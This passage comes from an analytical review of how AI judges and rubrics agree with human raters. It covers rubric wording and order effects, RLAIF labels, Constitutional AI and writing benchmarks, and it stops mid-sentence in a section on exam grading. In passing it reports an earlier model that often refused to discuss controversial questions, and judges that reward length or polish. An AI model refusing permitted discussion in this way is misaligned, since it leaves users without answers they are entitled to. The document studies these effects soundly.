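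InfoBench offers a cleaner comparison, because the same experts used both kinds of rubric and both covered the same requirements. The tau between the experts' overall scores and their shares of "yes" answers was still only about 0.54. One reason may be that the share counts every requirement equally, whereas an expert judging the whole response can treat one failure as worse than another. GPT-4o's two sets of scores agreed somewhat better, at 0.64, so an AI judge can be more consistent across two rubrics than the experts it is supposed to stand in for.

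### Examples as training for the AI judge

The human raters never saw the edited rubrics. Their marks came from existing datasets, so an edit could only bring the AI judge closer to marks already given under the original rubric. The experiment therefore can't show whether a better rubric would have changed the human marks, or whether people would have preferred the resulting ranking.

It does show that people and an AI judge can agree without reading identical text. For GPT-4o, agreement on essays rose as the two texts became less alike. The added examples included human marks, which showed the judge how people had applied the rubric, something the written criteria only partly convey. Human raters learn in much the same way. ASAP's instructions for the persuasive task describe how a committee picks sample essays for each mark, and they tell raters to rely heavily on these samples. The examples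 in the edited rubrics in effect train the judge as a rater, so Charney's objection applies to them too. They can teach a judge to reproduce a panel's marks whether or not those marks measure good writing.

Agreement also depended heavily on how clear the case was. On InfoBench, GPT-4o's holistic scores had a tau of 0.79 with the experts' average when all three experts gave the same score, and 0.22 when all three gave different scores. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the average of three conflicting scores is unreliable. Still, a high overall figure may come mostly from the clear cases.

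Both models were from 2024 and already old when the study appeared. Newer models may gain less from examples or be better at applying many criteria at once, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

### Same meaning, different form

Adding examples gives a judge new information. Other researchers have changed only the form of a rubric and kept its meaning, so a perfect judge would give the same scores as before. The experiment on renumbered score levels described earlier was one such test.

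In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini three versions of each rubric: the original, one that listed the same text in reverse order, and a paraphrase. In the paraphrase, for example, an explanation that was "crystal clear and completely logical" became writing with "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning". Agreement with human scores tended to shift more for methods in which the judge worked directly from the rubric text. The shifts mattered less for a dataset with short, simple criteria. A small shift under the paraphrase may be a reasonable response to a small change in meaning, but that doesn't explain a shift under the reversed order, which kept the same text.

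Their remedy, also called RULERS, has a language model turn the rubric into a fixed checklist once, before any grading begins. The judge then answers each item with 0, 1 or 2 and supports its answers with evidence from the text. A last step adjusts the scores to the spread of human marks, using up to 200 examples that people have graded. This method was generally stable across the three versions. On a set of argumentative essays it reached a weighted kappa of 0.71 with human marks, against 0.54 for a judge that scored directly from the rubric and received the same final adjustment. (Weighted kappa treats a near miss as less serious than a large one.)

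The order in which a rubric lists its score levels also affects the scores judges give. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treated a five-level rubric as a multiple-choice question. They rotated the levels so that each score appeared equally often in each place on the list. A judge that responded only to the descriptions would then choose each place 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place more often (28%) than the last (17%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was almost even. Telling the judges to ignore the order did not remove the effect.

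When a judge scored several criteria in one request, moving a criterion to a different place in the list also changed its scores significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The largest change in a criterion's average score was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. This is another reason to score criteria in separate requests.

Such effects can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, first with the levels in their usual order and then with scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, because a single order gives mostly whole-number scores and an average does not. Averaging also improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, by as much as 0.08. About two-thirds of the gain came from the first three orders.

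The range of the scale has some effect on how closely human and AI scores agree. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Unlike Huynh and colleagues, they changed the instructions for both the humans and the AI judges. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average AI score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The differences are small, and the best scale varied by task. For open-ended answers from MT-Bench, it was 0–10.

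The type of task mattered far more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the correlation between people's and AI judges' scores was 0.91 for sentence similarity, but 0.58 for summaries and 0.52 for MT-Bench answers. When the AI judges scored the same items on all three scales, their scores were also less consistent for MT-Bench answers (average intraclass correlation 0.74) than for toxicity (0.95). A rubric's form thus seems to matter most where the criteria leave the most to judgment, which is also where a developer would most like to know what people prefer.

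### Unstable scores and incomplete rubrics

If a score changes when only the rubric's layout has changed, the judge is applying the rubric inconsistently. A developer can detect this without human graders by shuffling the rubric's levels and scoring the same answers again. Averaging scores over several orders, scoring each criterion separately, or fixing a checklist in advance can reduce the problem.

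None of these measures will reveal or repair a rubric's omission of something people value. The judge may apply the rubric perfectly, in any order and any wording, and still rank answers differently from how people would. Only people who judge the answers without that rubric can expose the problem, as in the worked example earlier. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can stabilize a rubric but will preserve its flaws.

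The two faults also affect agreement figures differently. Instability tends to lower agreement between an AI judge and people who use the same rubric, so fixing it usually raises the figure. An omission need not lower agreement, and may raise it by giving graders one less thing to disagree about. For example, under the rubric for ASAP's persuasive task, raters look past mistakes in spelling, punctuation and grammar, because pupils wrote a first draft in 45 minutes and had no chance to correct it. This is defensible, and it spares raters disagreement over how heavily to penalize misspellings. But one of the five schools of thought among the 1961 readers cared most about mechanics. An AI judge that followed the ASAP rubric flawlessly would agree closely with ASAP's trained raters and still rank many essays differently from those readers.

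## AI feedback for summaries and dialogue: adding the human raters' instructions

When Huynh and colleagues edited an AI judge's rubric, they left the human marks unchanged. Lee and colleagues had earlier run a similar test on the labels that RLAIF depends on. They compared an AI judge given detailed rating instructions with one given almost none. They also trained some models on AI labels and others on human labels, then asked people to rate the results. The study first appeared in 2023 and its models are long out of date, but it is the founding comparison of AI feedback with human feedback.

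### Constitutional AI and its evaluators

RLAIF began a year earlier at Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used an AI judge instead of people for part of the labelling, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The judge saw a prompt meant to draw out harmful behavior, two answers and a written principle, and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles, which they chose in a way they call "fairly ad hoc".

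Before training anything, the researchers tested whether language models could pick the better answer in each of 438 pairs. The largest models did nearly as well as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the researchers had assembled the pairs and decided on the better answers themselves, so the test measured agreement with their own standard.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished models and preferred the one trained on AI feedback to those trained on human labels for harm. But they also had instructions, which told them to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. In the team's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting model often refused to discuss controversial questions. The new model's developers wanted to end this, so the crowdworkers' preference for it partly reflects a rule that matched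 the training goal. According to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, the rule also explains why two comparison models, both trained on human feedback, did not differ more in harmlessness.

### How Lee and colleagues made their labels

Lee and colleagues studied three tasks: summarizing posts from the website Reddit, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Their main judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model tuned to follow instructions but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. They labelled each pair of answers as follows:

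1. The judge received a preamble describing the task, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the text and the two answers.
2. The researchers read off the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as its next word, and rescaled them to add up to 1.
3. They repeated this with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the results. Even this large model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs.

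In some versions the judge first wrote out its reasons, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. To measure agreement, the researchers counted only which answer had the higher probability:

alignment = (1/D) × Σ 1[the AI's more probable answer in pair i = the human's choice in pair i]

D is the number of pairs, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A judge that gives the human's choice a probability of 51% therefore scores as well as one that gives it 99%.

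Lee and colleagues used two styles of preamble. For summaries, they told the judge in "Base" that it was an expert rater and asked which summary was better. In "Detailed", they added a paragraph each on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and asked which summary best met those standards. They describe "Detailed" as resembling the instructions human raters typically receive. The table gives the judge's agreement with human choices when the prompt included no worked examples.

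| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Base, with reasons first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, with reasons first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The detailed instructions raised agreement by 1.3 percentage points for summaries and 0.7 for harmlessness, and lowered it by 0.2 for helpfulness. Each figure is based on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so sampling error could move it by about 1.5 points in either direction. Both prompts were tested on the same pairs, so the comparison between them is more precise than that, but any real effect was small.

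This counts against the simple claim that shared instructions produce the agreement. If they did, a judge without them should have done much worse, as in the hate speech experiment described earlier, where people without detailed guidelines agreed about 20 points less often than people with them. Here agreement depended far more on the model than on the preamble. On summaries, it was 62.7% for the smallest version of PaLM 2, 73.8% for the next size up and 78.0% for the largest.

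Worked examples did not help much either. Under the Base prompt, two examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%. But examples lowered agreement on summaries, which fell to 69.8% with eight examples under the Detailed prompt. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judge model may already have been capable enough at assessing summaries and helpfulness that the examples interfered.

### What the human raters had read

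The experiment removed the instructions only from the AI judge's prompt. The human labels came from datasets that other teams had built years before, so they stayed the same whichever prompt the judge received. The meaning of the 76% therefore depends on what the original raters had read.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements and then wrote detailed instructions for a larger group of paid raters. The raters were to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post, was clear and accurate, served the same purpose as the post, was concise and matched its style, giving more weight to the qualities nearer the top of the list. During training, the raters saw which summary the researchers had chosen in some pairs, and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked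 fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

The opening lines of Lee's Detailed prompt paraphrase these instructions, but its four criteria come almost word for word from a separate sheet, which Stiennon's team wrote for raters who scored single summaries from 1 to 7. The four criteria do not include concision or style. The Detailed prompt is therefore close to the raters' text but not identical, and a prompt with the exact text might have added slightly more.

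The dialogue labels, by contrast, come from an earlier Anthropic project, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which contrasts ways of using human raters, quotes the project's aim as "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean". The team vetted workers by the quality of their conversations and did not exclude anyone for disagreeing.

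The crowdworkers had some guidance. For the helpfulness task, they received a page of advanced instructions to choose the more helpful and honest answer, to be suspicious of web links and made-up statistics, and to prefer a direct reply to idle chat. Bai, Jones and colleagues report that workers still often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. For the harmlessness task, workers tried to make the assistant misbehave and then picked the more harmful of two answers. Lee's Base prompt for that task also asked for the more harmful answer, so the judge and the crowdworkers were at least answering the same question.

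Lee and colleagues print their Detailed wording only for summaries, but human raters' instructions also appear in prompts for dialogue. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the prompt for an AI judge of harmlessness contains several phrases that closely follow Anthropic's advanced instructions, including a request to consider the response carefully and use overall judgment.

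In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the summary labels are prescriptive and the dialogue labels lean towards descriptive, so the same small effect of the Detailed prompt means something different in each case.

With summaries, the Base judge agreed with people who had learned a rubric. This could be because the rubric describes what most readers like anyway. The judge could also have learned the same norms in training, since advice that a summary should be clear, accurate and complete is common in textbooks and online. In that case it would act as if it had a rubric even without one in its prompt, and, like the judge in the worked example at the start, it could agree with trained raters far more often than with unaided preference. Nobody collected unaided preferences between these summaries, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

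The dialogue labels are closer to unaided preference. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of some 320 pairs, while Lee's Base judge matched crowdworkers on 68% to 69%. The pairs were different, and Bai, Jones and colleagues suspected that theirs were unusually hard. Still, the judge seems to have predicted the crowdworkers' choices about as well as another person could, without detailed criteria. Either shared values or shared surface habits would explain this.

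Firmer instructions would probably have made the human labels more uniform. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues screened their raters, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a chat room. Raters who supplied training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. The tasks also differed, so the instructions may not explain all of the gap from 63%. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset of safety labels, reports a change within one project. The researchers and their annotators had disagreed over what counts as a harmless reply to a harmful prompt, and the researchers blamed criteria that were too simple. After they revised their approach, agreement rose by about 15%.

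### Does the AI judge agree better than people do?

Lee and colleagues compared their best result for summaries, 78.0%, with a human agreement rate of 73% to 77% and concluded that the judge performs well in absolute terms. The two figures are not comparable. Stiennon's raters had marked their preferences on a nine-point scale of confidence, and Lee's team tested the judge only on pairs where the rater had chosen one of the two most confident points at either end. The human figures include doubtful choices too, and leave out only pairs on which someone had no preference.

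Stiennon and colleagues provide a better benchmark. For each rater, they calculated a confidence threshold above which they expected the rater's choices to match the researchers' 80% of the time. These thresholds varied between raters, while Lee's cut-off was the same for everyone, so 80% is only a rough guide. It suggests that the AI judge did about as well as a person on confident choices, but no better.

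The 80% figure also helps to check whether the instructions made so little difference because the human labels were too noisy for any judge to match them more often. Suppose that a rater and a researcher each pick the better summary with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.80 when p is about 0.89. A judge that made no errors would therefore match the rater's confident choices about 89% of the time. The Base judge matched them 76.1% of the time, so it could have improved by about 13 points, and the detailed instructions improved it by 1.3.

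Discussion seems to raise agreement more than written instructions do. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The pairs they discussed may not have been typical, but the increase resembles the one in Narayanan's study, where summary experts agreed more after seeing each other's scores.

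### How people judged the trained models

Agreement matters here because the labels are used to train models, so Lee and colleagues also tested the resulting models. For each task, they trained one model on AI labels and another on human labels, then had people compare each with a baseline that had not gone through reinforcement learning. Because longer answers can look better, they also estimated the results for answers of equal length.

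| Result | As measured | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 52% | 50% |
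| Answers rated harmless: AI feedback | 88% | 91% |
| Answers rated harmless: human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Answers rated harmless: baseline | 64% | 64% |

The evaluators' instructions matter as much here as the original raters' did. For summaries and helpful dialogue, evaluators saw a post or conversation with several answers and ranked them by quality, without ties. For harmless dialogue, they rated each answer separately as harmless or harmful. Three people judged each item, and their rankings agreed reasonably well. Lee and colleagues publish no written criteria for the evaluators, and the only instruction on the screen they reproduce is to rank by quality. Unless the evaluators had other guidelines, their judgments were close to unaided preference.

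The labels used to train the two dialogue models also came from Base prompts. For helpfulness, the judge had to discuss how helpful and honest each answer was before choosing, and for harmlessness it saw two examples. So neither the judge nor, apparently, the evaluators had a detailed rubric for dialogue. Yet people preferred the AI-trained model to the baseline about as often as they preferred the human-trained model to the baseline. This result is better evidence than any agreement figure in the study that the judge and the public have something in common.

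For summaries, part of what they share seems to be a preference for length. The AI-trained model's summaries averaged 164 characters, the human-trained model's 161 and the baseline's 132. After adjusting for length, the AI-trained model's lead over an even split falls from 21 points to 9. Some of the lost lead may have been a fair reward for including more of the post, and the researchers acknowledge that the adjustment is imperfect. Adjusting for length makes little difference in helpful dialogue.

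The results for AI and human feedback may also have been equal partly because an AI judge helped select the models on both sides of the comparison. Training produces many versions of a model, and Lee's team had to choose which to keep. They shortlisted four by reward, then had a language model compare their answers with the baseline's and inspected a dozen examples by hand. They did this for every model trained with reinforcement learning, including those trained on human labels.

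The harmlessness result is the most striking, because AI labels produced a better model than human labels did. Crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful answer of each pair, and Bai, Jones and colleagues thought this taught models what to avoid without teaching them how to respond well. But the AI judge labelled the same kind of pairs and answered the same question, so the design can't explain why the AI labels worked better. One possible explanation is that a single judge applies a more consistent idea of harm than a changing group of crowdworkers. The measure is also narrow, because Lee's evaluators rated these answers only for harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues point out that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

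In a side experiment on summaries, the reward model that agreed less with people led to the summaries they preferred, which raises doubts about agreement figures in general. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on labels from the Base prompt and another on labels from the Detailed prompt with reasons. On held-out pairs, the first matched human choices 77.9% of the time and the second 74.2%. After reinforcement learning, however, people preferred the summaries from the second 59% of the time, or 55% after adjustment for length. With only two models, this could be a fluke, and the experiment can't show whether the criteria or the written reasons made the difference. Still, detailed instructions might improve a model more than their small effect on agreement suggests.

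### Testing the effect of criteria on other tasks

Evidence from three tasks and one family of models is limited. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, ran a similar test with eight datasets and 34 criteria, covering news summaries, stories, conversations and reasoning problems. They gave AI judges three prompts of increasing detail. The first asked for a score from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The second named the criterion that people had rated, such as "logicality", without defining it. The third added a definition and a description of each score, taken from the datasets' guidelines for human annotators.

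GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.414 under the general prompt, 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion and 0.469 when it included the full rubric. Nearly all the gain came from naming the criterion, which identified what people had been rating. The full rubric helped some weaker models more. It raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 for Llama 3 8B but lowered it from 0.367 to 0.334 for Phi-3.

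Averages hide some large effects. For harmlessness, the average correlation across judges was 0.749 with the name alone and 0.928 with the full rubric. For one set of stories, rated by people on qualities such as whether the plot obeys common sense, it rose from 0.273 to 0.340. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that full rubrics help most when a criterion is unusual. Defining a word like "fluent" or "relevant" adds little because models already apply its ordinary meaning reasonably well. If an organization gives such a word its own meaning, its instructions will probably matter more, and agreement under them will be weaker evidence of shared values.

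The researchers also tested perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is for a language model, without giving the model instructions or asking it for a verdict. Perplexity is low when the model assigns the text a high probability, word by word. On criteria about writing quality, it correlated at 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for the scores that judges gave when prompted. The calculation uses no rubric, so this agreement can't come from following one. It probably arises because people and models both favor familiar, fluent prose. That preference is superficial if the aim is to find the better answer, but people were sometimes asked to rate fluency itself.

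Like Lee's labels, these human ratings existed before the experiment and came from people with guidelines. The human raters in two more recent checks also had instructions. In *SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, the judge Gemma 4 31B was asked which answer was more helpful and agreed with most of three crowdworkers, who had detailed instructions, in 76% of cases. That rate comes from only 50 prompts, so the true rate could easily be 12 points higher or lower.

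*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' ability to decide for themselves, has a larger sample. Its researchers gave 468 people materials as similar as possible to the judge's and collected about five ratings for each of 900 answers. The judge, OpenAI's o3, had an alpha of 0.583 with the average human score. A typical person had an alpha of only 0.320 with the average of the others, so sharing the materials did not make people agree closely. The researchers tended to side with o3 in the cases they examined where it differed from the crowdworkers, perhaps because the crowdworkers lacked knowledge or time. But the researchers had designed the test, so they would also side with o3 if it applied their criteria more faithfully than the crowdworkers did. They would have needed ratings from people who had never seen the materials to distinguish between these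 explanations.

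## Writing tasks and national exams: what remains when the rubric is removed

When Lee and colleagues took the detailed instructions away from an AI judge, it agreed with people almost as often as before. Two experiments from 2026 took rubrics away from groups of AI judges and measured how well the judges agreed with each other. The results seem to conflict. Agreement fell by more than half in one experiment when each judge wrote its own rubric, but deleting the criteria in the other made no measurable difference as long as the judges kept the official answer. Neither experiment included human graders, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that AI judges can agree with each other more than they agree with people.

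### Four rubric conditions

In the first experiment in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three AI judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored answers by 32 language models to 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The tasks came from the WritingBench collection, which also supplied the standard rubric of five criteria per task, each scored from 1 to 10. The judges graded every answer at 11 temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is), for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

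The researchers suspected that the judges agreed because they all rewarded fluent prose, confident tone and tidy formatting. To test this, they devised a procedure called MERG, in which a judge works through four stages:

1. It writes down what it knows about this kind of text and the standards that apply to it.
2. It lists biases it might fall into, such as favoring long answers.
3. It writes a rubric with five dimensions for the task.
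4. It scores the answer on each dimension, citing passages as evidence, and combines the scores.

For a Gothic horror story, the standard rubric had criteria such as "Suspense" and "Grammar". MERG produced "Atmospheric Dread Construction" and "Restraint in Revelation".

Song and colleagues then varied how much of the rubric the judges shared, using answers from only two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of judges. The third row covers only Gemini and GPT because Claude wrote the rubric.

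| Condition | What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rubrics | Only the MERG procedure | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Common names | Five dimension names (content, style, structure, language, creativity), with each judge writing its own scoring criteria | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Claude's rubric | A full rubric for each task | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Fixed rubric | A full rubric prepared in advance and reused at every temperature | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

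Common names alone more than doubled the correlation. Sharing the rest of the rubric added almost nothing on average, but the effect differed between pairs of judges. With the fixed rubric, Claude's scores correlated with those of the other two at 0.67 to 0.75, higher than with common names alone. Although Gemini and GPT were also using identical text, the correlation between their scores fell from 0.59 to 0.42 on one model's answers and from 0.68 to 0.31 on the other's.

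### What the 62% figure means

Song and colleagues conclude that rubric structure accounts for about 62% of total agreement, and describe this as a rise from 0.24 to 0.62. Two different quantities happen to have the same digits here. One is a correlation, the average under common names:

(0.543 + 0.702) / 2 = 0.62

The other is a share. The average with own rubrics was (0.224 + 0.254) / 2 = 0.24, so the part of the later correlation that appeared only once the judges had common names is:

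(0.62 − 0.24) / 0.62 = 0.62

The claim therefore holds only as a share of the agreement in the common-names condition. Under the standard WritingBench rubric, the correlations for the same two models were 0.64 and 0.67, an average of about 0.66. Relative to that average, common names restored about 92% of the agreement the judges lost when they wrote their own rubrics.

Correlations also don't divide neatly into parts. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, and measured that way, common names account for about 85% of the agreement, not 62%. The starting point is uncertain too. Elsewhere in the paper, Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 for MERG on the same two models' answers and do not explain why these are so much higher than 0.22 and 0.25. Starting from those higher correlations, the share would be only 23%.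 Common names clearly raised agreement, but the experiment does not establish by how much, and it cannot support their wider claim that most agreement reported in the literature comes from shared rubrics.

### Was the earlier consensus empty?

Song and colleagues believe that the original agreement was largely an "illusion", which disappeared once MERG made the judges consider substance. Their main example is a Chinese education company's pitch to investors. They report that judges using the standard rubric gave it more than 9 out of 10 and missed that a 2021 policy had banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Under MERG, Gemini still gave it 9.9, but Claude gave it 6.5 and GPT 3.7.

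The example is weaker than it looks because, in the comments in the paper's appendix, Claude and GPT both describe the company as a provider of vocational education and mark it down for not explaining how the policy affects it. That is a real omission, but a less serious one than proposing an illegal business.

A simpler explanation for the low agreement is that judges with different rubrics measure different things. Suppose an answer has four independent qualities, and two judges value all four equally. If each judge writes a rubric that covers only two qualities, and the rubrics have one quality in common, their scores will correlate at 0.5 even if neither judge makes mistakes. If the rubrics have nothing in common, the correlation will be zero. Yet these judges share all their values and would agree perfectly if they both scored all four qualities.

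The results for Gemini and GPT fit this explanation. Their scores correlated at 0.28 and 0.19 when each used its own rubric, but at 0.61 and 0.65 when both used Claude's. They could apply a common standard in similar ways, so much of their earlier disagreement must have come from differences between their rubrics. The effect of common names is also less suspicious, because a name can specify what to measure without dictating the judge's conclusion. Murugadoss and colleagues found that naming the criterion gave GPT-4 Turbo nearly all the benefit of a full rubric in matching human ratings.

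The figure of 0.24 is further from random than Song and colleagues suggest. The 53 human readers in the 1961 essay study, who also had no common criteria, had a median correlation of 0.31. The two models in the rubric experiment were also among the five whose answers produced the least agreement under the standard rubric, so agreement across all 32 might have fallen less.

The researchers' best argument that MERG did more than add noise is that its effect varied by subject. Agreement rose by 0.22 for education and 0.27 for academic writing, which have established professional standards, and fell by 0.06 for literature. The changes for finance and politics lay between those for literature and academic writing. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall result, because agreement over all tasks fell by 0.14 to 0.22 but didn't fall by more than 0.06 in any subject they describe. Correlations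 within subjects can change differently from the correlation across all tasks, and the estimates for each subject are very rough because each had only 12 to 19 tasks.

### Evidence from human preferences

Song and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human labels and so cannot say which method is more accurate. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) did compare its rubrics with people's choices. For each of 300 requests, five trained annotators chose the better of two answers or called a tie. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched their choices 87% of the time when it used five criteria written for each request, 65% with one general list, and 59% with lists that experts had written for each subject.

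Song's judges shared request-specific criteria of this kind in the standard condition, so their agreement probably had some substance. The annotators had some guidance too, since they judged each answer by what the request asked for, and the criteria came from the same requests. But they did not need the rubric to reach their verdicts, so those verdicts are better evidence of a common standard than agreement between AI judges.

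Rubrics that models write for themselves can also be poor. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers with human preference labels, chosen to include difficult cases such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Experts wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. An AI judge picked the preferred answer 83% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 54% with model-written ones. People's accuracy fell slightly more with the model-written rubrics, from 92% to 61%, so the main problem was the rubrics rather than how the AI judge applied them. Song's judges may similarly have disagreed because their rubrics left out things that matter.

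Zhang and colleagues also provide some support for Song's suspicion about surface features. With no rubric, GPT-4o-mini chose the preferred answer in only 40% of these pairs, which is below chance. Ordinary pairs would mislead it less often, but AI judges can evidently make the same mistake as one another when polish and quality conflict.

### Why rankings agree better than scores

When Song and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the 100 tasks, the judges' rankings of the 32 models correlated at 0.99. Their scores for single answers under the same rubric correlated at only about 0.72. Averaging can explain this gap, which the researchers call a paradox.

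Suppose that the quality of one model's answers varies with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and that each judge adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two judges' scores for single answers then correlate at:

1.6² / (1.6² + 1²) = 0.72

Averaging over 100 answers reduces the error to 0.1 points. The models' average scores ranged from 1.22 to 7.77, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the correlation between two judges' averages would be:

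1.6² / (1.6² + 0.1²) = 0.996

The same judges, grading the same way, thus produce both figures. But averaging does not remove systematic error. If all the judges overrate a model with a polished style, that error remains in every average, and the rankings will still agree.

The wide range of models also makes a high correlation easier to reach. Eight of the 32 had not been trained to follow instructions, and some of their output was incoherent. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that a high correlation between rankings of search systems is likewise easier to reach when the set is larger and more varied. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found in *The Progress Illusion* that AI judges' correlation with human judgments was low when the models compared were close in ability.

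Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared AI judges' rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question and vote for one of two anonymous answers without a rubric. Five judges compared the same answers in 4,000 of these contests between nine systems. Their median kappa with the individual votes was only 0.22. This understates their agreement somewhat, because the judges could call a tie and the researchers had excluded tied votes. A single vote is also a noisy guide to what most users prefer. The judges' rankings of the systems matched the human ranking better, with a median Kendall's tau of 0.67, which means that 6 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the wrong order. But tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, so the quality of the ranking depended heavily on the choice of judge.

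RLAIF cannot rely on this averaging in the same way, because each verdict in training concerns particular answers. Even Song's figure of 0.72 does not quite measure what training requires. The researchers calculated it separately for each model, across its answers to 100 different tasks, so two judges could reach it by agreeing on which tasks the model handled badly. RLAIF depends on judges identifying the better of two answers to the same task.

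Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, then compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given, partly because GPT-5 often gave several answers the same score. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, the figure rose from 21% to 61% on a separate set of pairs. The weakness of single-answer scores therefore applies more to training that uses rubric scores as rewards than to the pairwise form of RLAIF that Lee and colleagues used.

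Agreement was also lower on better answers. At the lowest temperature, the average correlation between judges was 0.81 on answers from the raw models and 0.76 on answers from models trained to reason before answering. Song and colleagues think that judges rely on surface features when an answer has no obvious faults. But they also report that scores were closer together among the best models, which tends to lower correlation even if the judges' errors are no larger.

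### Exam questions with two fixed points

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, explains this problem in a study of 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams, including short answers, essays, mathematics and drawings that the models described in words. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before replying. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times. Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, but the two are worth keeping apart because Lin's most important result depends on the difference.

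Lin had no human examiner's marks for comparison, so he added two answer sheets whose scores should be obvious. One was empty, and the other contained the official answers, where the exam boards had published them. The empty sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings. The official answers averaged 99% of full marks, and only 3 of 288 gradings gave them less than 90%.

These fixed points rule out a panel that agrees because it gives everything the same mark, but they are easy tests because a judge that has the official answer only has to recognize a copy of it. They don't check the marks between the two ends, where people might disagree about how much a partly correct answer deserves.

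For the models' own answers, the intraclass correlation was 0.92. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. Some of that 95.6% must come from harder questions earning lower marks, just as differences between prompts raised the overall correlation in Landesberg's data. Even so, the judges gave very similar marks, and six more expensive judge configurations, added as a check, produced nearly the same scores.

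### How bunched scores lower reliability

Six of the questions had no published criteria, and on these the intraclass correlation was only 0.47, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for the rest. It would be natural to conclude that the judges disagreed more without criteria. Lin warns against this, because the coefficient also falls when the answers' marks are close together:

reliability = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation due to judges and error)

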